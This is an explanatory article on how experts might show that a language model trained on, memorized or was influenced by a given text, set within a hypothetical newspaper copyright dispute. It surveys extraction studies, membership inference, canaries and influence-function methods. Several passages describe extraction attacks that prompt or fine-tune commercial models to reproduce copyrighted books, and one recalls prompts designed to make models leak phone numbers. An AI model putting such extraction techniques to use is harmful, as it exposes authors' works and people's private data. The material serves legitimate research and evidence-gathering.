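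By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages with at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 tries. A passage with a 10⁻²¹ chance of appearing on each try would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to reach a 95% chance. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that someone could realistically obtain.

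A very improbable passage can help the newspaper show that the model trained on its article, but not that users could read the article through the chatbot. The book thresholds also have no certified error rate, because each is just the highest score in one comparison book. Evidence far above the threshold is therefore safer. For example, passages at least 100,000 times more probable than the book's threshold still covered 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

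### A disputed extraction study

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report much more extraction from commercial models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. They then prompted the models with summaries of excerpts from other books and sampled 100 answers per excerpt. The paper reports that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

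*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) disputes the 85–90% figure, which counts every word of the book that falls within a match of five or more words in any of the answers. Five-word matches can easily occur by chance. Cooper, a co-author of the extraction studies described above, published the critique after prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the criticized paper.

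The summaries in the prompts may also have supplied the matching words. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk to the marsh, a model can write a matching sentence without having memorized it. The researchers removed matches of five consecutive words between the prompt and the output, but this misses words the model rearranged. Cooper wanted them to repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. They had instead tried fine-tuning on artificial stories, and GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

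A later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* breaks the matches down by length. When models further trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels were tested on other authors' books, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. The paper also reports much lower scores for comparisons with unrelated books. Those comparisons address chance matches, but not the possibility that the summaries supplied the words.

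The long matches are much stronger evidence, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. Some passages exceed 460 words, and matches of more than 50 words cover 68.9% of *Coraline* for GPT-4o. An expert could use those passages to show that a model memorized particular books, without citing the 85–90% figure.

### What extraction rates do not show

Nicholas Carlini led several of the early studies of memorization, and lawyers on both sides of copyright cases cite them. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) writes that, for such cases, the studies support only the conclusion that models sometimes output training data. He and his colleagues designed prompts to make models leak private information such as phone numbers. They reported a lower bound on how much a model had memorized and did not estimate how often ordinary users would see memorized text.

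For example, the first study found 600 memorized passages in GPT-2. Some people cite this as the total, but the researchers had checked only 1,800 candidates by hand. In a study of image models, they found 109 near-copies. A court filing compared these with the 175 million images the researchers had generated, but that total included 500 images for each of 350,000 training examples. Carlini says that 350,000 is the correct denominator, and that even this doesn't give a rate useful for copyright.

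He recommends that lawyers collect their own evidence about the model and works in dispute. The newspaper would therefore need to test the chatbot's model on the newspaper's article, because a study of *Harry Potter* doesn't show whether the model memorized a report on school water.

### Why membership inference cannot prove training

Most training text is not memorized well enough to extract, but membership inference tests for weaker signs that a model trained on a given text. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognize how the target model's predictions differ between records it trained on and records it did not. Simpler versions check whether the target model's loss on a text is below a cutoff.

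A low loss may mean that the model trained on the article, or that the article is easy to predict. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag items that are only similar to training data. They imagine an auditor who presents such a test to a judge, and an accused company that responds by showing how often the test fails on similar items. The newspaper would face this problem if the model had trained only on a rewritten version of its story.

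Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the problem is more basic. The relevant false-positive rate is

P(the test flags the article | the model trained without the article)

To measure it, someone would have to train comparable models without the article and count how often the test flags it anyway. An outsider has neither the training data nor the money for this. Zhang and colleagues consider three substitutes and reject them all:

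- **Newer texts.** The expert can measure how often the test flags texts written after the model's training. But new texts differ from old ones in their dates and subjects, so the test may only be telling old from new.
- **Matched texts.** She can select old and new texts that look alike. Zhang and colleagues argue that this leaves a weak test that applies to few cases.
- **Unpublished drafts.** She can compare the published article with drafts that nobody outside the newspaper saw. But other sites may have quoted the published version, so the model could favor it without having trained on the article itself.

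The objection to newer texts also applies to the extraction tests that use them as controls. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues acknowledge that their error rates depend on how well the controls match the tested texts, and that this matching is a best effort. But with long passages, the gap in probability can be too large for a difference in date to explain. In the 2025 study of open-weight models, the threshold for extraction was 10⁻³, and no passage in a newly published novel reached even 10⁻¹⁵ with the standard prompt, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

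*The Access–Similarity Lens*, by Saha, Huang and colleagues, proposes two rates for judging claims that a model was trained on a work: how often the test detects training on the work, and how often it reports training that did not happen. Both rates are defined over models trained with and without the work. The standard is clear, but it requires the same retraining that Zhang and colleagues say outsiders cannot do.

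### Planting canaries

A publisher can avoid the problem by adding something random to a text before publishing it. Researchers call this a canary. Suppose the newspaper puts a random nine-digit number in each article. Later, the expert measures the model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives that the newspaper could have chosen. If the model never trained on the number, the real one is no more likely to rank near the top than any other. The chance that it is among the k numbers with the lowest loss is therefore at most

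k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible choices. With a billion nine-digit numbers, the chance of a place in the top 1,000 is at most one in a million. This bound requires no retraining and no knowledge of the rest of the training data. It does require that the newspaper chose the number at random and can prove which number it chose. If a billion comparisons cost too much, the expert can estimate the rank from a random sample.

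Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a publisher adds to its texts and can later test for, and extraction of long passages. Extraction can work even for articles that the newspaper published without a canary or watermark. A canary also can't show which copy the model used if another site copied the article with the number in it. If the real number ranks in the middle, the canary test has found nothing, but the model may have trained on the article without memorizing the number.

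### When the answer paraphrases its source

Ahmed and colleagues encountered paraphrase when they tested GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*. The model wrote a scene with the book's characters and plot, including a pale figure that emerges from the trees to face Ser Waymar. None of it counted as extraction, because no passage was close enough to the original wording. The model could have learned the scene from the novel, a summary or fan fiction, and the extraction test doesn't show which.

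The chatbot's answer about school water raises the same difficulty. It shares a figure and a few ordinary words with the article, so each kind of evidence leaves something open:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains open if the answer paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| A high BM25 score | The article and the answer share distinctive words | Whether the model trained on the article, and whether a source with different wording mattered more |
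| An exact match in the complete training data | The matching words were in the training data | Which document supplied the fact, since short matches may occur in many |
| Extraction of a long, unusual passage | The model trained on that passage, in the article or in a copy | Whether the model used the article for this answer |
| A positive membership inference test | The model's predictions look like those for training data, with an unknown error rate | Whether the model trained on the article or on something similar, and whether either affected the answer |
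| A high rank for a random canary | The model trained on a text containing the canary, with a known limit on the error rate | Whether that text affected the answer |

The phrase "14 of 60" is far too short to support an extraction claim by itself. The expert should look for a long and unusual passage elsewhere in the article, preferably one that the copies left out or changed. If the model reproduces that passage but not comparable passages from newer articles, the newspaper has good evidence that its article was in the training data. The newspaper would still need to show that the model learned the figure from the article and not from the city's own report.

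## Estimating a training document's influence from gradients

Retraining the model without the article would show directly whether the article was needed, but even small experiments like this take a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how language models learn grammar, reports about 5,700 hours of GPU time just to check its attributions by retraining. Influence functions instead estimate this leave-one-out effect from the finished model. Statisticians devised them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

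### Deriving the influence function

Suppose the training data consists of n documents, z₁ to zₙ. With ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on document z and θ for the weights, training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

Now give the article z a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimizes L(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ). Call the resulting weights θ(ε). If ε is 0, these are the actual weights. If ε is −1/n, the article's term cancels out, which has the same effect as deleting the article. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use the standard derivation, which predicts the result of deletion from how the weights start to move when ε leaves zero:

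1. At a minimum, the gradient is zero: ∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0.
2. This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0, that gives H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z; θ) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. It records how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes.
3. Solving for the movement of the weights gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.
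4. If the weights keep moving at this rate until ε reaches −1/n, then θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ).

The newspaper cares about a behaviour f, the log-probability of "14 of 60", and not about the weights themselves. The gradient ∇f records how f responds to each weight. Multiplying it by the change in the weights, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the estimated leave-one-out effect:

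f(θ) − f(θ₋z) ≈ −(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

A positive result means that the article made the figure more probable. Training on the article moves the weights in the direction −∇ℓ. H⁻¹ enlarges this movement in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because moving the weights there barely raises the loss on the other documents, and shrinks it where the loss curves steeply.

### The smallest case

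Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which it predicts for every input, and is trained on the data 1, 2 and 6. With the loss ½(θ − z)², the best weight is the mean, 3. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the second derivative is 1, so H⁻¹ is also 1. The formula predicts that deleting the 6 changes the best weight by (1/3) × (−3) = −1. The actual change is −1.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

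The formula underestimates the change because it divides by the curvature from all three numbers, including the third that came from the 6. Dividing by the remaining curvature, 2/3, would give exactly −1.5.

If we repeat each value 100 times and delete a single 6, the formula predicts a change of −3/300, or −0.01000, and the true change is −3/299, or −0.01003. The error drops from 33% to 0.3%. But if we delete all 100 sixes, the predictions add up to −1 and the mean again moves by −1.5. A large collection makes the formula accurate only when the deleted part is small.

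### Which assumptions large models break

The derivation needs three things:

- training has reached a true minimum of the loss (step 1);
- the Hessian has an inverse (step 3);
- the change is small enough for a straight line to describe it (step 4).

Large models violate the first two assumptions. Developers stop training before the minimum, to save money or because further training would make the model worse on new text. In large networks, many settings of the weights also work equally well. If a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. The loss is flat in that direction, and a Hessian with a flat direction has no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula is then undefined. The third assumption is usually safe for one article among billions of documents, but not for a large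 group of documents.

To get a matrix they can invert, researchers replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation of the Hessian that never has negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, so no direction is flat. In the example with three numbers, a λ of 0.1 changes the prediction from −1 to −0.91. The analyst chooses λ, so she can change the score without changing the data. In their survey, Deng and colleagues point out that λ is hard to tune and that too small a value makes the scores much less accurate.

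### Why the scores often disagree with retraining

Koh and Liang (2017) demonstrated influence functions on a deep network with only 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested a range of other networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). For a small network that classifies irises, the rank correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by further training was 0.97 if the training penalized large weights, but 0.51 if it did not. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

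Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

1. **Starting point.** Leave-one-out retraining starts from random weights, but the formula starts from the finished ones.
2. **Damping.** The term λI holds the weights near those of the finished model.
3. **Unfinished training.** If the original training stopped early, much of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and not from the deletion.
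4. **Straight line.** The formula ignores curvature in the path the weights take.
5. **Approximate inverse.** For any sizeable network, software can only approximate H⁻¹ times a gradient.

The study measured each source of disagreement on classifiers, image models and a small language model by deleting 20 random training examples one at a time. Most of the disagreement came from the starting point, damping and unfinished training. The formula's actual errors, which come from the straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

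So the formula gives a fairly accurate estimate, but of something other than leave-one-out retraining. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the finished weights θˢ and looks for new weights θ that minimize

D(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where D measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved. In words, the new model should fit the article slightly worse while its other predictions and its weights stay close to what they were. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, the influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.01 with retraining from scratch and 0.99 with the PBRF. For a deeper network, ResNet-20, the figures were −0.06 and 0.76.

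Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are therefore not fragile, and that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled examples. This is a fair defence for debugging, but it doesn't help the newspaper much, because the PBRF describes a finished model nudged away from the article rather than the model a but-for test requires, which never saw it. The two can give different answers if the article changed how the model learned from later documents. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss changes of this kind, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the model. The mismatch also extends beyond old, small networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies of large language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data.

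### Methods that need only the finished model

A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries. That is far too many to store, so every practical method replaces the Hessian with something smaller.

**Gradient similarity** omits the Hessian. The score is −∇fᵀ∇ℓ(z; θ), which is proportional to the change in f after one more small training step on the article. A common variant divides by the lengths of both gradients, so that long or unusual documents don't score high just because their gradients are large. Both versions need the final weights and one gradient per document.

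**EK-FAC** keeps an approximation of the curvature. Grosse and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Treat each layer of the network separately and ignore interactions between layers.
2. For each layer, collect two sets of statistics over a sample of training text: the correlations among the values entering the layer, and the correlations among the gradients at its output.
3. Assume that the two sets are independent. The layer's curvature matrix is then the Kronecker product of two small matrices, which means that every entry of one multiplies the whole of the other.
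4. Find the main directions of both small matrices, and measure how much the gradients actually vary along each combination of directions. This corrects part of the error from step 3.
5. Add λ to each of these measured values and divide by the result.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, and its full curvature matrix would have 280 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 17 million entries each.

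Accounting for curvature can change which words in a training document score as most influential. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked a small model for the town where Michael Jordan went to high school, and scored each token of a training paragraph that states it. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, gave the top score to the word "in", while EK-FAC, which accounts for it, gave the top score to the first part of "Wilmington".

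Grosse and colleagues ran EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights, though only on the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the weights. The remaining bottleneck was computing a gradient for every document in the pretraining data. This takes about as much computation as pretraining, and in the simplest procedure the analyst has to repeat it for every disputed answer. To reduce the work, they tried scoring only the 10,000 passages that a version of BM25 ranked highest, but this misses any influential document with different wording. They also tried compressing the gradients of many answers and scoring them all in one pass over a fraction of the data.

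They also found that a passage's influence fell to nearly zero if it mentioned the subject of the answer before the subject of the question. An article that opens with "14 of 60" before mentioning school water might therefore score close to zero on a question about school water, even though a reader would call it the obvious source.

**LoGra** compresses gradients before comparing them. It multiplies the values entering a layer by one small random matrix and the gradients at its output by another, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. With Liu and colleagues' settings, each layer's gradient shrinks to 4,096 numbers. An analyst can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for later questions.

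**TRAK** compresses the whole gradient with one random matrix, then uses the compressed gradients to approximate the Hessian in that smaller space. It also averages the scores over several trained models, which reduces random variation but requires training each of them. Its random matrix is much larger than LoGra's two, so compression takes much more compute.

**TrackStar** rescales compressed gradients with running averages that the optimizer (the program that updates the weights) kept during training, and gives every gradient the same length. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, recommend it for very large training sets because it stores very little per document.

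The compute needed for a full search matters less if the newspaper has already named its article. The expert can fit EK-FAC once, then compute gradients for the article, its copies and a few thousand control documents. She needs the full search only to claim that no other document had more influence.

### Methods that follow the training run

Another family of methods drops the assumption of a true minimum and tracks what happened during training. **TracIn** starts from the fact that each training step on the article moves the weights by −η∇ℓ, where η is the step size, and so changes f by about −η∇fᵀ∇ℓ. It adds up these changes over several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

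TracIn score = −Σ ηₖ ∇f(θₖ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θₖ)

With ten checkpoints, TracIn takes about ten times as much computation as gradient similarity. It also doesn't account for how later training changes the article's effect. In the example with three numbers and a step size of 0.1, each later step on the full data shrinks an earlier push by 10%. After 20 more steps, only 12% of the push remains, but TracIn still counts all of it.

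Unrolling accounts for this fading by multiplying the article's original parameter update by (I − ηₜHₜ) for every later step t, where ηₜ is the learning rate and Hₜ is the Hessian at that step. SOURCE approximates the product by dividing training into several segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each, so it needs only a few checkpoints.

**MAGIC** avoids that approximation. It treats each document's weight in training as a variable, trains the model, then works backwards through every step to compute exactly how f changes with each document's weight. This requires the complete training data in its original order, the model's starting weights, the optimizer's settings and software that repeats the run exactly. Each disputed answer needs its own backward pass through training. In the original version, the computation for N training steps grows in proportion to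 N log N. Quirke and colleagues reduced that to N, but their version uses more disk space.

MAGIC comes closest to answering the question a court is likely to ask, because it concerns the one run that produced the disputed model. But it still assumes a small change, so for the numbers 1, 2 and 6 it would also predict −1.

Some of these methods, such as TracIn, also assume plain gradient steps, but most developers use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients. MAGIC avoids this mismatch because it works backwards through the optimizer's actual steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older unrolling method to AdamW and reports better agreement with retraining in every setting tested, up to a language model with one billion weights. The remaining error grows with the step size and with the number of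 steps after the document. An expert should therefore trust a score less if the model trained on the article early in a long run.

### What each method needs and costs

| Method | What it needs besides the documents | Largest model in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Final weights | 110 billion weights |
| EK-FAC | Final weights, a sample of the training data | 52 billion; 110 billion with compression |
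| LoGra | The same as EK-FAC | 110 billion |
| TRAK | Final weights, ideally of several models | Models in the billions, for methods of this type on one GPU |
| TrackStar | Final weights, the optimizer's averages | 7 billion |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their step sizes | 110 billion for the calculation at one checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints, a sample of the training data | 1.5 billion |
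| MAGIC | The whole training run | 7 billion, for a small set of added weights |

The 110 billion figure comes from a speed test by Liu and colleagues, who scored only 512 training passages and did not check the accuracy. On four of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, gradient similarity processed 6.9 passages of 512 tokens per second, and EK-FAC with compression processed 5.6. At the higher speed, four GPUs would take about nine years to search a trillion tokens. With 4,000 GPUs and perfect scaling, the search would take a little over three days, so a large developer could do it but a newspaper could not.

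In another test, Liu and colleagues timed the methods on 64 test passages and 512 training passages of 128 tokens each, about as much text as a short novel. The times are in seconds on a single B200 GPU and exclude training the model:

| Method | GPT-2 (0.12 billion) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC with compression | 15 | 50 | 126 |
| EK-FAC | 17 | 447 | 3,444 |
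| AdamW version of unrolling, compressed | 28 | 103 | 170 |
| TrackStar | 34 | 289 | 368 |
| SOURCE | 846 | 28,026 | Out of disk space |
| MAGIC | 1,265 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

Part of the difference is due to software. Liu and colleagues ran TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC in Bergson, a rival to their own library. Bergson's EK-FAC took 4,560 seconds on Qwen2.5, compared with 447 seconds for their own implementation.

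Quirke and colleagues ran MAGIC on a model with seven billion weights by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. They trained on 130 million tokens, mostly related to biosecurity, and scored each token's effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when random tokens were removed. The retraining checked the scores on a sizeable model, but only for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and the newspaper's article was probably in the far larger pretraining data.

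Lack of access often rules out a method before lack of computing power does. The makers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final weights, so outsiders can use SOURCE and MAGIC only on their own fine-tuning runs. With a closed model, the newspaper needs the developer's cooperation or a court order even to compute gradient similarity. It should ask early for the checkpoints, the data order and the optimizer's records, since the developer may have no reason to keep them.

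### Scoring a trait instead of an answer

Some disputes are about a tendency and not about one sentence, for example whether a set of training conversations made a chatbot give dangerous medical advice. Scoring the loss on a single bad answer tends to find documents that share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, score a trait instead. They represent it as a direction v among the values inside one layer of the model, such as a direction that separates malicious answers from ordinary ones. If a(x; θ) stands for the layer's values on a test prompt x, the behaviour becomes

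f(θ) = vᵀ a(x; θ)

and the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

Researchers fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion weights, on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained, and had another model grade the answers for malice. For the smaller model, concept influence did best on all four datasets.

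The full method took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about the same as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues also derive faster versions by dropping parts of the formula. The fastest takes 57 seconds. It omits the Hessian and the gradients and measures only how strongly a training example activates the direction v. An example can score high because it resembles what the model would have written anyway, in which case training on it changes little. Until someone retrains the model without the high-scoring examples, these scores are evidence only of resemblance.

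Every version also depends on whether the direction v represents the trait. The opposing expert should ask who chose v, which examples they used, and whether a different choice would change the ranking.

### What a score means

A plain influence function score is the predicted change in f if the document were removed and the model otherwise stayed close to its finished state. If f is a log-probability, a score of 0.011 corresponds to a predicted drop in probability from 95% to about 94%. Scores from methods that rescale the gradients, such as TrackStar, can't be interpreted even this way and are useful only for ranking.

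A high score also doesn't show what the document taught the model. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that the score may come from a feature that occurs alongside the one of interest. The newspaper's article might raise the probability of "14 of 60" by teaching the model the figure, or by teaching it that reports on the city's schools give numbers out of 60. To tell these apart, the expert can also score the article for a false figure, such as "31 of 60". If the two scores are similar, the article taught the model the "out of 60" pattern.

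The scores can't be read as shares of credit, because they need not add up to the quantity in dispute. In the example with three numbers, the formula says that the 6 raises the mean by 1, while the 1 and the 2 lower it by 0.67 and 0.33. These scores total zero, although the mean is 3. At a true minimum, the gradients of all training documents cancel out, so their scores always add up to zero. Large models stop short of the minimum, but their scores still need not add up to the quantity in dispute. Someone could discard the negative scores and rescale the rest to 100%, but then the 6 would get all the credit for a mean of 3. Shapley values do add up, but Quirke and colleagues note that computing them exactly takes 2ⁿ training runs for n documents, which is more than a billion for 30 documents.

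A score is also not a probability. It has no upper limit, it changes with λ, and different methods produce scores on different scales. Even a cosine similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the article contributed.

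## Measuring how often training-data attribution is right

To find out how often attribution scores are right, researchers need cases where they already know which documents mattered. They have three main ways to create such cases:

| Check | What the researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on random subsets | Train many models, each on part of the data, and compare the results with the method's predictions | Mistakes about single documents, because each subset leaves out many at once |
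| Planting facts | Add invented facts to the training data, so that only known documents state them | Mistakes about ordinary facts, which a model can often learn or guess from several places |
| Filtering the corpus | Remove everything with a certain property, confirm by retraining that the model loses the matching ability, and see whether the method ranks the removed text high | Influential documents that the filter did not match |

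### Retraining on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the effects a method predicts and the effects measured by retraining the model on random subsets of its training data. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and compared four methods on 50 test passages. The last column uses each correlation to estimate how often the method puts a pair of subsets in the right order, assuming roughly normal distributions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

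| Method | LDS | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 94% |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 63% |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 59% |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 56% |

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report a similar gap in *MAGIC*. When they removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training examples, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects, while the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose to 20%, because it extrapolates linearly.

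MAGIC's scores are so high partly because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the data. With f for the measured behaviour and f̂ for the prediction, the average squared error has two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

The second part is random variation between training runs, which no method can predict from the data. Holding the randomness fixed eliminates it. The comparison is then about what this particular model would have done with different data.

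The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight changes the model's response only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the method then can't attribute anything to documents from those first steps. Analyzing each disputed answer also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

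Scores for pretraining are much lower. *STRIDE* (2026) reports tests on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, using 256 subsets of the pretraining data for each size. TracIn's LDS was between 0.09 and 0.15, and a method that compares the models' internal representations scored about 0.07. By the same conversion, these methods order only 52% to 55% of pairs correctly.

### Measuring single deletions

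Deng and colleagues studied attribution methods that follow the training run and tested their predictions for single examples. They removed one example from the only training step that used it, then repeated the rest of the run exactly. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for the older method, which assumes plain gradient steps, and for their version, which accounts for the AdamW optimizer.

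| Model | Largest step size tested | Smallest step size tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network for handwritten digits | 0.075, then 0.205 | 0.715, then 0.786 |
| Convolutional network for the same task | 0.015, then 0.090 | 0.526, then 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.372, then 0.734 | 0.480, then 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.156, then 0.276 | 0.330, then 0.665 |

Deng and colleagues divide the error into three kinds. The first arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the developer used, mainly one with the wrong optimizer. The second comes from approximations, such as treating the path of the weights as a straight line. The third, which was small, comes from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat calculations exactly. After they corrected for the optimizer, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation.

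The step size used in training affects attribution accuracy so much that a correlation measured on one training run is weak evidence of the method's accuracy on another. An expert can't choose the step size of the disputed model, because the developer has already trained it, so she should validate the method on a run with the same settings.

Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that estimates the size of each example's error without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. An expert could use it to identify which scores to distrust, though it measures the error in the model's weights, not in the answer.

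### Planting facts that only known documents state

It is easier to tell which documents taught a model a fact if the fact is invented. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces a benchmark called CATT, which uses fictitious facts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with four billion weights, on these facts. In one task, each fact was a new function that always returns the same value, such as f2 returning v2. In the other, each fact was a rule for sorting objects, such as sending stalled vehicles to a certain queue. The test questions used wording that did not appear in any of the training documents.

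The researchers varied the number of documents that taught each fact from 1 to 50. If N documents taught a fact, recall was the share of them that the method ranked in its top N. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods all stayed below 0.35. On the sorting task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

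The researchers then added distractors, which look like the test questions but describe a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to about zero, even with a single document per fact, and EK-FAC's dropped too. Increasing the number of facts had much less effect. A newspaper story that many sites copied, in a corpus full of other articles about school water, combines the two conditions that lowered recall most, which are several documents per fact and distractors.

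Part of the decline may not reflect attribution errors. When 50 documents teach the same fact, each has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, yet CATT counts all 50 as correct answers. The benchmark establishes that the group taught the model the fact, but not how much each document contributed.

### Why averaging hides the important words

The CATT researchers found that much of the decline had another explanation. A document's score is usually an average over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The usual training loss makes this worse. With p for the probability that the model gives to the actual next token,

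∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

The loss on the right is the negative log-odds. The usual gradient is 80% as large as the log-odds gradient for a token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.2, but only 1% as large for a token with a probability of 0.99. A model that has learned the figure "14 of 60" predicts it confidently when it processes the article again, so the words that matter most to the newspaper contribute almost nothing to the article's usual gradient.

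The researchers switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With distractors and 50 documents per fact, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01 without either change. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Together, the two changes improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over the benchmark's settings.

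Another test of the changes, on an older collection of facts, involved removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. When the most documents were removed, the changes increased the drop in the model's accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Nearly all of this improvement came from the new loss, since keeping only the top tokens changed the drop by at most six points.

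The right number of tokens therefore depends on the documents, and an expert in a real dispute has no known answers to help her choose it. She could also try several numbers and pick the one that favours her client. CATT's answers were also single tokens, while "14 of 60" takes several.

### Filtering a property out of the training data

The researchers behind *Under the Influence* tested influence functions on pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and used properties that occur naturally in text:

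1. Remove every sentence with the property, such as a grammatical pattern or the two names that make up a fact.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on what remains.
3. Keep the test sentences that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Rank the training sentences by how much more they favour the right version of the test sentence than the wrong one, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

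These are the best results of three methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC) for the models with the most training data:

| Property | Example | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Rules for questions and for words such as "anymore" | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
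| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a general corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | The same kind of fact | 26% |

The search was easier than a real one because sentences supporting the fact were more common than in the full corpus. To save computation, the researchers ranked a sample of five million sentences plus all the sentences that supported the fact. The ranking also relied on a wrong version of each sentence for comparison. An expert could use "31 of 60" as the wrong version of the newspaper's figure, but a disputed paragraph has no obvious wrong version. For reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore", ranking by the right version alone was not enough.

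Filtering was a poor test for most facts. The Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the facts its corpus supported right, but only 261 of them passed the third step. It still got the others right after the researchers removed the matching sentences, perhaps because the filter missed some or the answers were guessable. The results also come from one training run for each amount of data.

### When a miss is still an influence

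In K-FAC's results for facts on Wikipedia, 66% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named only one of the fact's two entities, for example Paris but not France, and 19% named both. The test counted only sentences naming both as correct, but some of the others may also have affected the model's answer. A model that has processed many sentences about France is more likely to answer "France" to any question about a country, including questions where that is the right answer.

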